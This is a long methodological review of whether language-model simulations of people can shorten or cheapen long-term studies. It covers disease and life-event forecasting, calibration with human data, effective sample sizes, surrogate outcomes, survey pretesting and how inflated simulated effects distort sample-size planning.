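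The people in this test were new to the model, but its training data included other people's records from the same decades, so it had already learned from how patients fared in that period. In a stricter test, Shmatko and colleagues stopped the training data in June 2020 and checked forecasts for July 2021 to July 2022. When the model compared two people of the same sex and similar age, only one of whom went on to get a disease, it ranked that person as the higher risk in about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On records from 1.9 million Danes, without any retraining, the figure was 67%. This is good evidence that patterns of disease carry over from one year to the next and from one country to another.

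The researchers warn against treating the forecasts as evidence of cause and effect. In one of their own checks, they found that the model was influenced by which participants' files included hospital records. It had learned that people with one hospital diagnosis are much more likely to get another, and it predicted blood poisoning at eight times the rate for them. Part of that difference reflects illness, but part of it reflects whose files were complete. The prediction is sound as a forecast of what the next file will contain, but it would be badly wrong as an estimate of how a hospital visit affects a patient.

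### Marriages, jobs and school grades

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to life events in *LifeSentence*. They wrote out the biographies of about 65,000 members of a long-running German household panel as dated events, such as starting an apprenticeship at 18 or marrying at 26, and trained a language model with 24 billion weights to continue them. Because the model had already learned from ordinary text how apprenticeships relate to certificates, they hoped it would need data on fewer people than a model trained from scratch. An earlier Danish project, life2vec, had used records of six million people.

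Given a history cut off at a random point, LifeSentence correctly predicted the next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method without a language model. The difference in timing was much larger. LifeSentence predicted both the event and the person's age correctly in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. When LifeSentence predicted the right event, it also got the exact age 57% of the time, compared with 26% for XGBoost. Some events are easy to predict, since military service that starts will nearly always end. But prompted simulations have been particularly weak on timing, so this result is encouraging for training on real histories.

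There is older evidence that more data and better methods can only do so much for individuals. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict how American children's lives would turn out. For one of the six outcomes, school grades at age 15, they had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age 9, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, report that the best entry reached an *R*² of 0.19, where

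*R*² = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions / average squared error of guessing the mean)

The best of these methods had an *R*² of 0.19, so its typical error was only 10% smaller than that from predicting the average grade for every child (the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9).

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the error into two parts. Learning error arises when a model misjudges the average outcome for children with a given record, and better methods or data on more children can reduce it. The rest, which they call irreducible error, arises because children with identical records turn out differently. One girl's father died after the last measurement used for the predictions, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75, because during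 that term he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games.

A language model's general knowledge could reduce learning error, and may have done so in LifeSentence. But a nine-year-old's record doesn't include later events, such as a death, so no model can extract them from it. Such events should be less of a problem over a month with a chatbot than over six years of childhood, because fewer of them can happen. They also matter less for average effects, because in a large randomised trial they are about equally common in every group. They matter a great deal for predicting which users will end up like Asha.

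### Household panels and weekly posts

Two teams have used panel data to simulate individuals without any training. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, put the survey answers of 500 members of the same German panel into prompts and asked three openly available models 183 questions that had been left out of the prompts. The best simulations scored 78.8% for accuracy, but this measure gives credit for near misses, so an answer of 6 where the person said 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83%. They cite another study, on the Twin-2K-500 data, in which random answers scored 63% for accuracy and a simulation with no personal information scored 73%. The correlation of 0.59 between simulated and real answers across people is more informative, because it shows that the simulations predicted fairly well who would score higher than whom.

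In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) built simulations from a European survey of people over 50, using about 175 answers for each person. Simulations based on demographics alone gave too many correct answers to questions about finance and too few "don't know" answers. Using the fuller records reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

Neither study tested whether the simulations can predict change. Garzón and colleagues used a single wave, from 2021 and 2022. Kinzinger and Hartmann measured the closeness, ranking and spread of answers. But the data for such a test already exist, because both panels have surveyed the same people for years.

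Social media offers a faster record. *Britain's Mood, Entailed Weekly* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024) describes work in progress on tracking public mood from week to week using adapters, like the one that turned Llama into Centaur. The aim is to let researchers put survey questions to a model trained on what people have recently written online. The team noted that it still had to validate the approach on factual questions and seasonal trends.

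If this method works, it could show how a country's mood changed without a survey. But different people may post each week, so the result is more like a series of separate surveys than a longitudinal study. It would also have no information about Asha unless she posts about her chatbot. An adapter can learn the mood of week 30 only from what people write that week, so the method saves the cost of a survey, but researchers still have to wait until then.

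### Nobody has used it for long enough

Delphi-2M can forecast the decades after a diagnosis because many people received the same diagnosis decades ago. The longest record of anyone using a chatbot released last week covers one week, so no training data can include a person who has used it for six months.

Panels will be slow to fill the gap. The European survey collects a new wave about every two years, so a system released just after one wave can't appear in the data until the next, and only if someone has added a question about it. Records long enough to show lasting consequences must also have started long ago. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports unusually good results using essays by Britons born in 1958, but cautions that their path through education may not resemble that of today's pupils.

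A researcher could instead train on users of earlier chatbots and assume that people will respond to the new one in a similar way. That assumption is most plausible when the new system differs only in degree. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five levels of chatbot warmth, so a model trained on their data might reasonably forecast how people would respond to a month with a chatbot whose warmth falls between two of those levels. The data would be much less informative about a chatbot that telephones users after a day of silence, because nobody in the trial experienced anything like that.

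Researchers could test this assumption on past releases by training a model on records of one chatbot's users over their first six months, forecasting how its successor's users would behave over their first six months, and comparing the forecast with what happened. The companies' usage logs would suit this test because they are dated and cover several versions. They record who came back and how often, but not who was sad to stop or who could still do the work unaided. Users also chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot.

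If people respond differently to each new system, the records have to come from that system's own users. No record will cover six months of use until six months after the release, and a six-month trial that enrolled its participants on release day would also be finished by then.

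## Correcting simulations with human data, and why this saves people more than time

Even if simulated participants can't shorten a six-month study, they might reduce the number of people it needs. A researcher could follow 200 people instead of 270 and use simulations to make up for the lost precision. This works only if the researcher deals with the simulations' errors, and Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so.

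### Assuming a match or measuring the error

The first way, which they call heuristic, treats simulated and real participants as interchangeable once their results have matched in a related setting. For example, some researchers found that models reproduced the main effects in trust-game experiments, and argued that models could therefore be used to study human trust more broadly. The second way, statistical calibration, uses a sample of real human outcomes to estimate the error in the simulated ones and remove it.

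When a simulation matches human results in one setting, that is weak evidence that it will match them in another. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues describe, Cui and colleagues simulated 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Most published results are positive, so a model that produces an effect nearly every time will match most of them.

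Accurate answers don't guarantee accurate effects either, as Li and Ji found with climate messages. Egami and colleagues showed that predictions with 90% accuracy could bias a regression estimate by roughly 30%, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues conclude that heuristic matching is good enough for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. To justify using simulated answers in place of human ones without correction, a researcher would have to show that the model's errors don't change the estimate, and a researcher who could show that wouldn't need the simulation.

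### A corrected average

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average attachment to a chatbot after four weeks. She simulates 10,000 people, follows 200 real ones, and simulates those 200 as well. The basic calibrated estimate is

corrected average = average of the 10,000 simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) among the 200

If the 10,000 simulated scores average 58, the 200 real people average 44, and the simulations of those same 200 people average 60, the corrected estimate is 58 + (44 − 60) = 42.

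The real people's average was 44. The estimate is lower because the simulations of these 200 people scored 2 points above the simulations of the wider population, which suggests that the sample included, by chance, more people who get attached easily. The model's general bias cancels out, so if it had added another 20 points to every simulated score, the estimate would still be 42 (78 + 44 − 80). This holds however bad the model is, provided that the 200 are a random sample from the population the 10,000 represent and the model was not trained on their answers. To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher corrects each group's average and subtracts one from the other.

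An estimate can be free of bias and still be imprecise. With a very large number of simulations, the uncertainty of the corrected average comes from how much the errors vary among the 200. If real and simulated scores are equally spread and have a correlation of *r*,

variance of the corrected average = 2(1 − *r*) × σ²/*n*

whereas the real people's average alone has a variance of σ²/*n*. Below a correlation of 0.5, the correction therefore makes the estimate worse than ignoring the simulation.

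Statisticians avoid this by giving the simulation a weight, *λ*:

tuned average = average of the 200 real scores + *λ* × (average of the 10,000 simulated scores − average simulated score of the 200)

A weight of 1 gives the basic estimate of 42, a weight of 0 gives the human average of 44, and a weight of 0.5 gives 43. The best weight is *r* times the spread of real scores divided by the spread of simulated ones. At that weight, the variance falls to (1 − *r*²) × σ²/*n*. A study without simulations would need *n*/(1 − *r*²) people to match it, so

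effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

The table shows what 200 people are worth at each weight, assuming equal spreads and unlimited simulations.

| Correlation between real and simulated scores | Simulation at full weight | Simulation at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

Adding more simulated participants soon helps very little. With *n* people and *N* extra simulated participants, the variance falls by a fraction *r*²/(1 + *n*/*N*), which approaches *r*² as *N* grows. At a correlation of 0.5, adding 200 simulated participants to a study of 200 people makes it as precise as a study of 229 people. Adding 2,000 raises that to 259, and adding 10,000 raises it to 265, close to the limit of 267.

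### Right about the average, uninformative about people

The gain depends on whether the simulation correctly predicts who will score higher than whom. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, using simulations that the dataset's creators had made with GPT-4.1-mini. For a treatment effect, the relevant correlation is between real and simulated scores within each condition. If real and simulated people both score higher with a warm chatbot, that shared difference doesn't help the researcher predict which of its users will score highest.

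In the experiment on framing (describing the same choice in different terms), the simulated effect was close to the human one (*d* = 0.94 compared with 0.76), which is a success by the usual standard. But the correlation within conditions was only 0.003, so the simulations could not have replaced even one participant. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the simulated effect went in the wrong direction, yet those simulations could have made 200 participants as informative as about 214. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, which would make 200 participants as informative as 200.2.

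Wang and colleagues then imagined a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample and wanted simulations to make up the rest. This requires

*r*² > 1 − 0.9, so *r* > 0.32

In 500 random samples for each of the 12 experiments, 6,000 in all, the simulations never made up for the missing participants. With a much smaller planned study (114 people out of 128), they succeeded in 17.8% of samples for the best experiment. That experiment's correlation was only 0.26 in the full data, so most of the successes came from samples where the correlation looked higher by chance.

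A person's profile has little to do with many of these tasks, so the simulations may have lacked relevant information. The researchers therefore added a study in which American Democrats and Republicans had guessed how the other party saw them. Party membership is clearly relevant there, and every simulation was given it. Across six models, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance reported for the newer models was 6.9%. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4.1-mini on both the average effects and the correlation. The newer of two Qwen models did better than the older one on the average effects, but its correlation was lower, at 0.187 compared with 0.195.

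Human data reduced the models' errors in these averages. With the weakest model, the gap from the human result fell from 75 points to 18 after correction with data from 25 people, and to under 7 with data from 500. But when the researchers had to estimate the weight from a small sample, the combined estimate was often less precise than the human data alone. A handful of people, such as the endoscopists at one hospital, is too few to estimate the weight reliably, even though calibration may be most attractive where participants are that scarce.

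Other applications have done somewhat better. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses in each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

The gain may be larger for attitude surveys. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's simulations of German panel members, simulated and real answers correlated at 0.59 across people. At that level, 200 people combined with simulations would give about as much precision as 307 people alone. But panel studies are meant to measure change, and simulations have been far worse at predicting how people depart from their own usual level than how they differ from one another.

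### What the extra precision costs

Even a small gain could be worth the money, because simulated answers cost so little. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive several estimators for randomised experiments that have human outcomes for some participants and predictions for all. One version uses a separate weight for each condition, which helps when the model predicts the control group better than the treated group. Another has the model predict what each simulated person would do in both conditions and uses the difference. This cancels out much of what is specific to each person, so the simulated part of the estimate is less noisy.

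Their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, works through an example with a $5,000 budget, where each human response costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on people pays for 1,000 participants and gives a standard error of 0.0595. The best mix is 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones, with two predictions each. It lowers the standard error to 0.0431, about what 1,900 people would give.

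However, the example uses invented data in which predictions and outcomes have correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77. With a correlation of 0.26, as in the best of the Twin-2K-500 experiments, the same mix would be worth about 1,030 people. With the median correlation of 0.028, it would be worth about 970, and the researcher would have done better to spend the $150 on people.

A long study can also gain precision from each participant's own first score. Suppose attachment at wave 1 correlates 0.7 with attachment at wave 4. Ordinary statistical adjustment for the wave-1 score then gives a randomised trial of 200 people the precision of an unadjusted trial of 392, without any language model. A simulation can add to this only by predicting what the first score leaves unexplained. If its correlation with that remainder is 0.1, the equivalent sample rises from 392 to 396.

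Better methods could gain a little more. *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?* (2025) proposes a correction that can vary by type of participant, and also uses predictions from models that have seen a few human examples. But no estimator can extract information about individuals that the predictions don't contain.

### The last measurement still has to happen

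Calibration at week 4 uses the difference between real and simulated scores at that point, so some participants still have to complete the four weeks. In the earlier formula for a study's length, *T* = *R* + *D* + *A*, the period *D* that people must live through doesn't depend on the number of participants. Even if real and simulated scores correlated perfectly, the study would need a few people, and *D* would still be four weeks.

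Correcting with the first wave instead doesn't work. Suppose people average 40 at wave 1 and their simulations average 45, so the correction is to subtract 5 points. By wave 4 the simulations average 70, which the correction lowers to 65. If the real average has stayed at 40, as it did for Asha, Ben and Carla, the corrected estimate is still 25 points too high. The model was wrong about how much people would change, and first-wave data can't correct that error because they were collected before any change could occur.

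The savings are therefore mainly in money. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 people plus simulations give about as precise an estimate as 267 people alone. Kirk and colleagues paid £20 to £40 a person for conversations, and at that rate recruiting 67 fewer people saves between £1,340 and £2,680. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the error reliably might be just as happy with the human data alone. For savings of this size, many probably would be, but the answer could be different in a medical trial that spends thousands on each patient.

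Needing fewer patients can save some time on recruitment. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed from 267 to 200, which shortens the study by nearly seven weeks at a clinic that enrols ten patients a week. A correlation of 0.1 saves about a day.

Staggered enrolment offers another way to save time. Suppose a trial enrols 20 people a week for ten weeks, and each takes part for four. The last group finishes at the end of week 13. By the end of week 10, seven groups (140 people) have finished, and the researcher can use the errors in their simulations to correct the simulations of everyone else. With a correlation of 0.5, the 140 can give as much precision as up to 187 people would without simulations, so the trial could report three weeks early and lose little precision. This is a fairly safe use of calibration, because the chatbot, the model and the questionnaire are the same for all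 ten groups. But the researcher still has to wait for the first groups to finish their four weeks.

### Borrowing the error from an earlier study

To avoid the wait altogether, a researcher could take the correction from a study that has already finished. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when this is valid. They are researchers at Spotify, and an A/B test is an experiment that shows users one of two versions of a product. From past experiments, they estimate a calibration function:

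calibrated outcome = average human outcome among people with the same background and the same simulated outcome

They then run the new experiment on simulated users only, convert each simulated outcome with this function, and compare the two groups. The result equals the human effect if two conditions hold. First, once the researcher knows the simulated outcome and the person's background, knowing which version the person saw must not help predict the human outcome. Second, a given simulated outcome must correspond to the same average human outcome in the new experiment as in the old ones.

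The researchers tested the method on an archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy, using GPT-4o-mini to predict how often people would click on each headline. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect. A straight-line correction missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors in experiments the researchers had held back, while two more flexible machine-learning methods came within sampling error of it. The researchers also recommend averaging several answers from the model for each person, because randomness in a single answer pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

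The 39% for Upworthy is an underestimate, but simulated survey experiments usually overstate effects. Multiplying a simulated survey effect by 2.6 (1/0.39), the correction for Upworthy, would turn one that was already five times too large into one 13 times too large.

Upworthy is also close to the best case, as Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* acknowledges. All the treatments were headlines, the outcome was a click, and there were thousands of past experiments to learn from. There are only a few month-long trials of companion chatbots. Suppose that in one trial, sadness at parting rose by 6 points in people and 15 in simulations, and that the simulated rise for a new chatbot is 20. If the model always overshoots by 9 points, people's sadness will rise by 11. If it always predicts two and a half times the real change, the rise will be 8. A single finished trial can't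 show which rule applies, and neither may hold for the new chatbot.

Wang and colleagues faced the same limit when they applied a correction from the political study to the Twin-2K-500 participants. Those participants had never answered the political questions, so the researchers could not check the result.

A borrowed correction also becomes less reliable over time. Spotify warns that a calibration function fitted today may not be valid in six months, because companies update and replace their models. A correction for a year-long outcome takes at least a year to learn, so the model may change before the correction is ready. Researchers can keep the model fixed by downloading its weights, if they are available, but people's reactions to chatbots may still change.

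Researchers can partly test both conditions on past experiments by holding one experiment back and predicting its result. Persson and colleagues say that nobody can verify the conditions for a new kind of treatment without human outcomes. They consider the conditions hardest to justify where simulation could help most, which for a long study means a system that nobody has used before.

### Early measures in place of late ones

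Medicine has long avoided some waiting by using surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements that stand in for later ones. For example, cancer trials often measure whether a tumour shrinks, because survival takes years to observe.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one forecast. They need two datasets. The first is the new experiment, with treatments and early outcomes. The second comes from other people whose early and late outcomes are both known, and it shows how strongly each early measurement predicts the late one. In the simplest case,

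late effect = sum over early measures of (effect on the measure × its weight in predicting the late outcome)

Suppose a warm chatbot raises first-week engagement by 10 points and first-Friday sadness by 5. In data on earlier chatbots, each additional point of engagement is associated with 0.1 more points of sadness in week 4, and each additional point of first-Friday sadness with 0.8 more. The forecast effect on week-4 sadness is an increase of 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 points.

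The method can save years. Athey and colleagues tested it on a California job-training programme that had followed participants at four sites for nine years. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and learned the weights from the other three. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was 35% smaller than the direct estimate's, because the forecast leaves out later ups and downs in employment unrelated to the training. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a similar forecast was indistinguishable from the real effect on 18-month revenue once the first month had passed.

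These forecasts use early measurements of real people, so they shorten the wait without simulating anyone. They depend on the condition that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. In symbols,

*Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*, *X*

which means that the late outcome *Y* is independent of the treatment *W* among people with the same early measures *S* and background *X*. The weights must also be the same in both datasets. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement. If clicks on informative advertisements usually lead to purchases, clicks look like a good surrogate. A clickbait advertisement gets plenty of clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so the forecast promises sales that never come.

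First-session ratings of a companion chatbot fail in a similar way, because the appeal of a warm manner declines. Suppose a user of a warm chatbot and a user of a cold one both rate their chatbot 70 out of 100 in the first session. If each follows the average trend in Kirk's trial, the warm chatbot's rating falls to about 67 by session 20, while the cold one's rises to about 74. The condition doesn't hold, because knowing which chatbot each person used helps to predict their late ratings even when their early ratings are the same.

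The simplest shortcut is to assume that the late effect on a rating will equal the early effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate". It would forecast an 11-point lead for the warm versions in week 4, but the real lead was about 4 points. It would also get the direction wrong for the choice of topic, because personal conversations started out more engaging than policy debates and ended up less engaging.

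Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures, since each may capture a route that the others miss. For the chatbot, an obvious addition is the trend over the first week, but it is hard to measure. If a person's rating varies randomly by 15 points from day to day, five sessions with about 800 people in each group would give an estimate that the gap closes by 0.36 points a session, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.46. Extending that trend to session 20 would put the warm versions anywhere from 5 points behind to 13 ahead.

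Hidden causes can make a surrogate unreliable even when the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through that surrogate. Suppose lonely people use chatbots heavily in the first week and are still attached months later. Historical data will then show that heavy early use predicts lasting attachment. If a new chatbot sends reminders that raise early use among people who aren't lonely, a forecast based on that data will wrongly predict that they become attached too. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such forecasts can overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, a change raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative for cases with hidden causes.

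Researchers can't detect any of these failures from the new experiment alone, because its late outcomes are missing. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of surrogates that have predicted long-term results in several finished studies. Six quarters of employment data could be an entry for job training. An entry for companion chatbots would require several completed trials with different chatbots.

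A researcher might try to skip collecting human data in the first week as well, by simulating the early measures and using them in the forecast. This would work only if the corrected simulation matched the human first week, and the human first week predicted week 4 for the new chatbot. An error in the simulation would carry through to the forecast. Persson and colleagues describe long-term outcomes as a compounded challenge for experiments on language models.

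## Using simulations to plan a long study

A long study needs weeks of preparation, and mistakes made at that stage are hard to fix later. If researchers discover in week 3 that a question is ambiguous, they can't reword it without making later answers incomparable with earlier ones, and starting again means repeating those three weeks. Simulated participants can help catch such mistakes beforehand without having to predict how people change.

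### Finding misread questions

Researchers usually test draft questions on a few people to find the bad ones. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests them on 50 simulated participants instead. Each participant has an invented biography and reasons in writing before answering. A second language model reads the reasoning and flags questions that participants understood differently. The researcher decides which criticisms to accept.

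Simulated answers don't need to be accurate to reveal a faulty survey question. One draft survey included a question about how often people had encountered online content that AI had created or modified. A simulated participant who knew little about AI reasoned that they couldn't tell, and answered "not sure". Another, who knew a lot about AI, expected to be good at spotting it and answered "often". Both were judging how well they could detect AI content instead of how much they had seen. A question that allows both readings is faulty, whatever share of real people would read it each way.

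One researcher tried the tool on a survey about women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia. It flagged questions about "the wife" and her husband's phone as unsuitable for the many participants who were widowed or had never married. It also flagged a question to people without a phone about whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. Her team had recently found and fixed similar problems during fieldwork.

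To test the tool, Hazra and colleagues collected criticisms of the AI survey from three sources and rated them from 0 to 3. The average rating was 2.44 for the tool, 2.31 for a language model that read the survey without simulating anyone, and 1.53 for a $200 pilot with six people. The first two scores are practically the same, but the tool found 49 important problems that the model alone missed, and missed 11 that the model found.

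The tool's advantage over the model may not come entirely from simulation. The tool produced 82 criticisms of existing questions, compared with the model's 34, but it used a newer model to write them. The raters had also helped develop the tool. A fairer comparison would have the same newer model criticise the survey repeatedly without simulated participants.

Twelve researchers then tried the tool on their own studies. Most found it useful, but it didn't reliably save them time. Of the 11 who compared it with reviewing a study on their own, four spent less time, five spent more and two spent about the same. Researchers who work in India and Ethiopia found some of the simulated people unconvincing, and one complained of a "1980s archetype" of Indians, but still thought the criticisms were sound.

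Researchers planning a long study should test the questions for every wave on simulated participants, because the same words can change meaning over time. Kirk's Friday question about sadness at parting, for example, took on a second meaning in the last week, when people were losing the chatbot for good. A simulated pilot that included the last Friday might have revealed this, even if it could not predict how sad people would be.

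### Rehearsing the software and the analysis

A month-long chatbot trial depends on software that sends reminders, stores conversations and delivers the right questionnaire on the right day. Some faults appear only late, such as a memory file that grows too long by session 15 of 20. If the researchers speed up the system's clock, simulated users can complete all the sessions in an afternoon and expose such faults before anyone enrols. The researchers can also tell some simulated users to skip days, quit in week 2 or paste in nonsense.

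A rehearsal with simulated participants shows whether the system runs, but not whether it works well for people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) compares an experiment on inferring people's writing preferences with a version that used GPT-4o to simulate the participants. The model failed to reproduce human biases and introduced its own, so the two versions led to different findings.

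Researchers can also rehearse the analysis. Hullman and colleagues suggest using language models to help invent datasets, including some that violate the researcher's assumptions, to test whether the analysis plan still works. The most useful datasets have a known answer. For instance, the attachment scores of Asha, Ben and Carla change, so an analysis that finds no change has failed. Researchers have long run such checks with random numbers, which still work for numerical scores. Language models help more with conversations and written answers, which are hard to invent in bulk.

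### Choosing among many versions

Simulations are cheap enough that researchers can test far more versions of an intervention than they could in a human study. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) reports simulating 5,700 participants across 19 studies for $60.49, or about 1.06 cents per participant. At that price, testing 100 opening messages for a chatbot, each on 100 simulated people, would cost about $106.

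The researcher then has to decide which versions to test on people. Statistical significance in the simulation is a poor guide. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, simulations produced significant results in up to 81% of cases where the effect was real and up to 83% of cases where it was absent. Suppose 10 of the 100 messages work. At those rates, the simulation would produce significant results for 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't. If the researcher kept only those messages, about 10% of them would work, the same share as before the screening.

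Ranking the messages by the size of their simulated effects should work better, because inflation distorts the order of the effects less than their sizes. Hullman and colleagues warn that such rankings are less precise than they look. They cite a study by Manning and colleagues in which simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects. If simulated and real effects correlate at 0.5 across 20 messages, the top-ranked message will on average be 0.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, while the true best would be about 1.9 better. Testing the top five in a human pilot is therefore safer than relying on the top-ranked message alone.

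A treatment effect that grows or fades over time is an interaction, because its size depends on the week. Simulations are worse at reproducing interactions than main effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replication work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of main effects but only 46 to 63% of interactions. In Kirk's month-long trial, personal conversations lost their early lead, so a simulation of first impressions would have picked the wrong topic. It could still have weeded out messages that confuse or offend people at once.

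### Preparing an adaptive health programme

Some health apps use reinforcement learning to learn which suggestion to give each user. The app tries an action, observes what the user does next, and adjusts. If it has no data to start from, it has to practise on its first users. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could supply some of the missing data.

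The researchers described a user to the model, such as a smoker who doesn't think preparing to quit is very important but feels confident about doing it. They also specified an action, such as sending the smoker a message from a human coach. The model predicted how much effort the user would put into the next activity and how the user's attitudes would change. The researchers used 500 such predictions per action to work out rules for choosing actions. They then tested these rules on artificial users built from the records of four real programmes, three on quitting smoking and one on mental wellbeing.

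Rules from all five models beat the worst or random choices, but only one matched the best rule that the real data could produce. That rule, for deciding when to add human feedback, came from Llama 3.3 70B, the largest Llama model tested. In the wellbeing programme, Llama 3.3 70B was also the only model whose rule beat one that ignored users' reactions. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning sometimes changed the predictions noticeably.

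Albers and colleagues also asked people, many of them students, to make the same predictions. The best models did about as well as they did, which suggests that much of the error arises because it is hard to imagine what someone else will do. The researchers infer that better models are unlikely to be much more accurate. That seems too pessimistic, because models may be able to outperform students who have never run such a programme.

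With 40 to 200 real records per action, the researchers could estimate users' reactions more accurately than with any number of predictions from the models or the raters. For an app with five persuasive strategies, that means 200 to 1,000 records in total. If 200 people use the app once a week and it tries all the strategies equally often, it will collect enough real data to replace the simulated data within one to five weeks. Until then, the simulated data can spare the first users some bad suggestions. Participants still quit smoking at their own pace, so the study takes just as long.

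### Why simulated effects give the wrong sample size

To plan a trial, researchers need to guess the size of the effect. For two equal groups and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

participants per group ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If the true *d* is 0.2, each group needs about 393 people.

Suppose the researchers take *d* from a simulation that inflates it by a factor of 4.9, the median for the best-informed simulations of Park and colleagues. The simulated *d* is then 0.98, and the formula gives a sample of only 17 people per group. Because the formula squares *d*, the inflation shrinks the study by a factor of about 24 (4.9²).

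A trial with 17 people per group would have about a 9% chance of detecting the true effect. After a month or a year, depending on the study's length, the researchers would probably find no significant effect and have to start again with more people. If they did get a significant result by luck, the estimated effect would have to be about 0.7 or more, over three times its true size.

Dividing the simulated effect by a typical inflation factor doesn't help much, because the factor varies widely. It was 3.3 in Park's quarrel experiment and 9 in the typist experiment. For a simulated *d* of 0.98, the first factor gives a sample size of about 180 per group and the second about 1,320.

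Low variation in simulated answers contributes to the problem. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a case in which simulated statistics gave a "wildly optimistic" sample size for this reason. In a long study, adjusting for first-wave scores can also cause errors. If those scores correlate at 0.7 with the final ones, the required sample falls from 393 to about 200 per group. If simulated people are too consistent and the correlation comes out at 0.9, the researchers will recruit only about 75 per group.

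A safer method is to choose the smallest effect that would matter in practice and recruit enough people to detect it. This doesn't require predicting the effect. Earlier human studies are a better source than a simulation for the spread of scores, the correlation between waves and the dropout rate.

### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

A researcher who simulates a study must choose a model, a prompt and settings, often with no clear reason to prefer one choice over another. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter by simulating 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about their feelings towards Black and white Americans. He simulated all 85 with 252 combinations of four choices: which of nine models to use, how much randomness or reasoning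 to allow, how much demographic detail to give, and whether to ask the questions together or separately.

Among the real people, the two scores had a correlation of 0.26. Among the simulated ones, it ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 with its randomness setting (temperature) at 1. The correlation was −0.18 at a setting of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

Some of this variation is chance, because a correlation among 85 people is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. Chance alone could spread this many results from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 around their average of 0.21. The actual range is much wider, so the choices matter, but the difference between 0.24 and 0.00 may be mostly chance. The human figure is also uncertain and could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.45.

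Still, the simulated correlation can greatly change how many people a researcher recruits. Detecting a correlation of 0.26 takes about 114 people. A researcher whose simulation gave 0.71 would recruit 13, and one whose simulation gave 0.17 would recruit about 270.

Picking the combination that best reproduces existing human answers may not help, because Cummins found that a combination's success on one measure poorly predicted its success on most others. For example, how well it matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire was practically unrelated to how well it did so on the other. In two more experiments, with 20,785 people, Li and Ji again found that simulations can give realistic answers but wrong treatment effects.

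### Registering the forecast before the data arrive

With 252 combinations available, a researcher can find one that supports almost any conclusion. Cummins recommends plotting the results of all plausible combinations so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice. He also recommends preregistration, which means that researchers publicly record which combinations they tried and which one they chose before they rely on it.

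In a long study, the team can add a stricter safeguard by also registering the trajectory that the simulation predicts. Before the first human wave, the team fixes the model version, prompts, number of runs and scoring method, and deposits the predicted average for each group at each wave. Predictions for individuals may need people's first answers, so the team can add these predictions between waves 1 and 2. It has to name one combination as its main forecast, because otherwise it could register all 252 and later point to whichever came closest.

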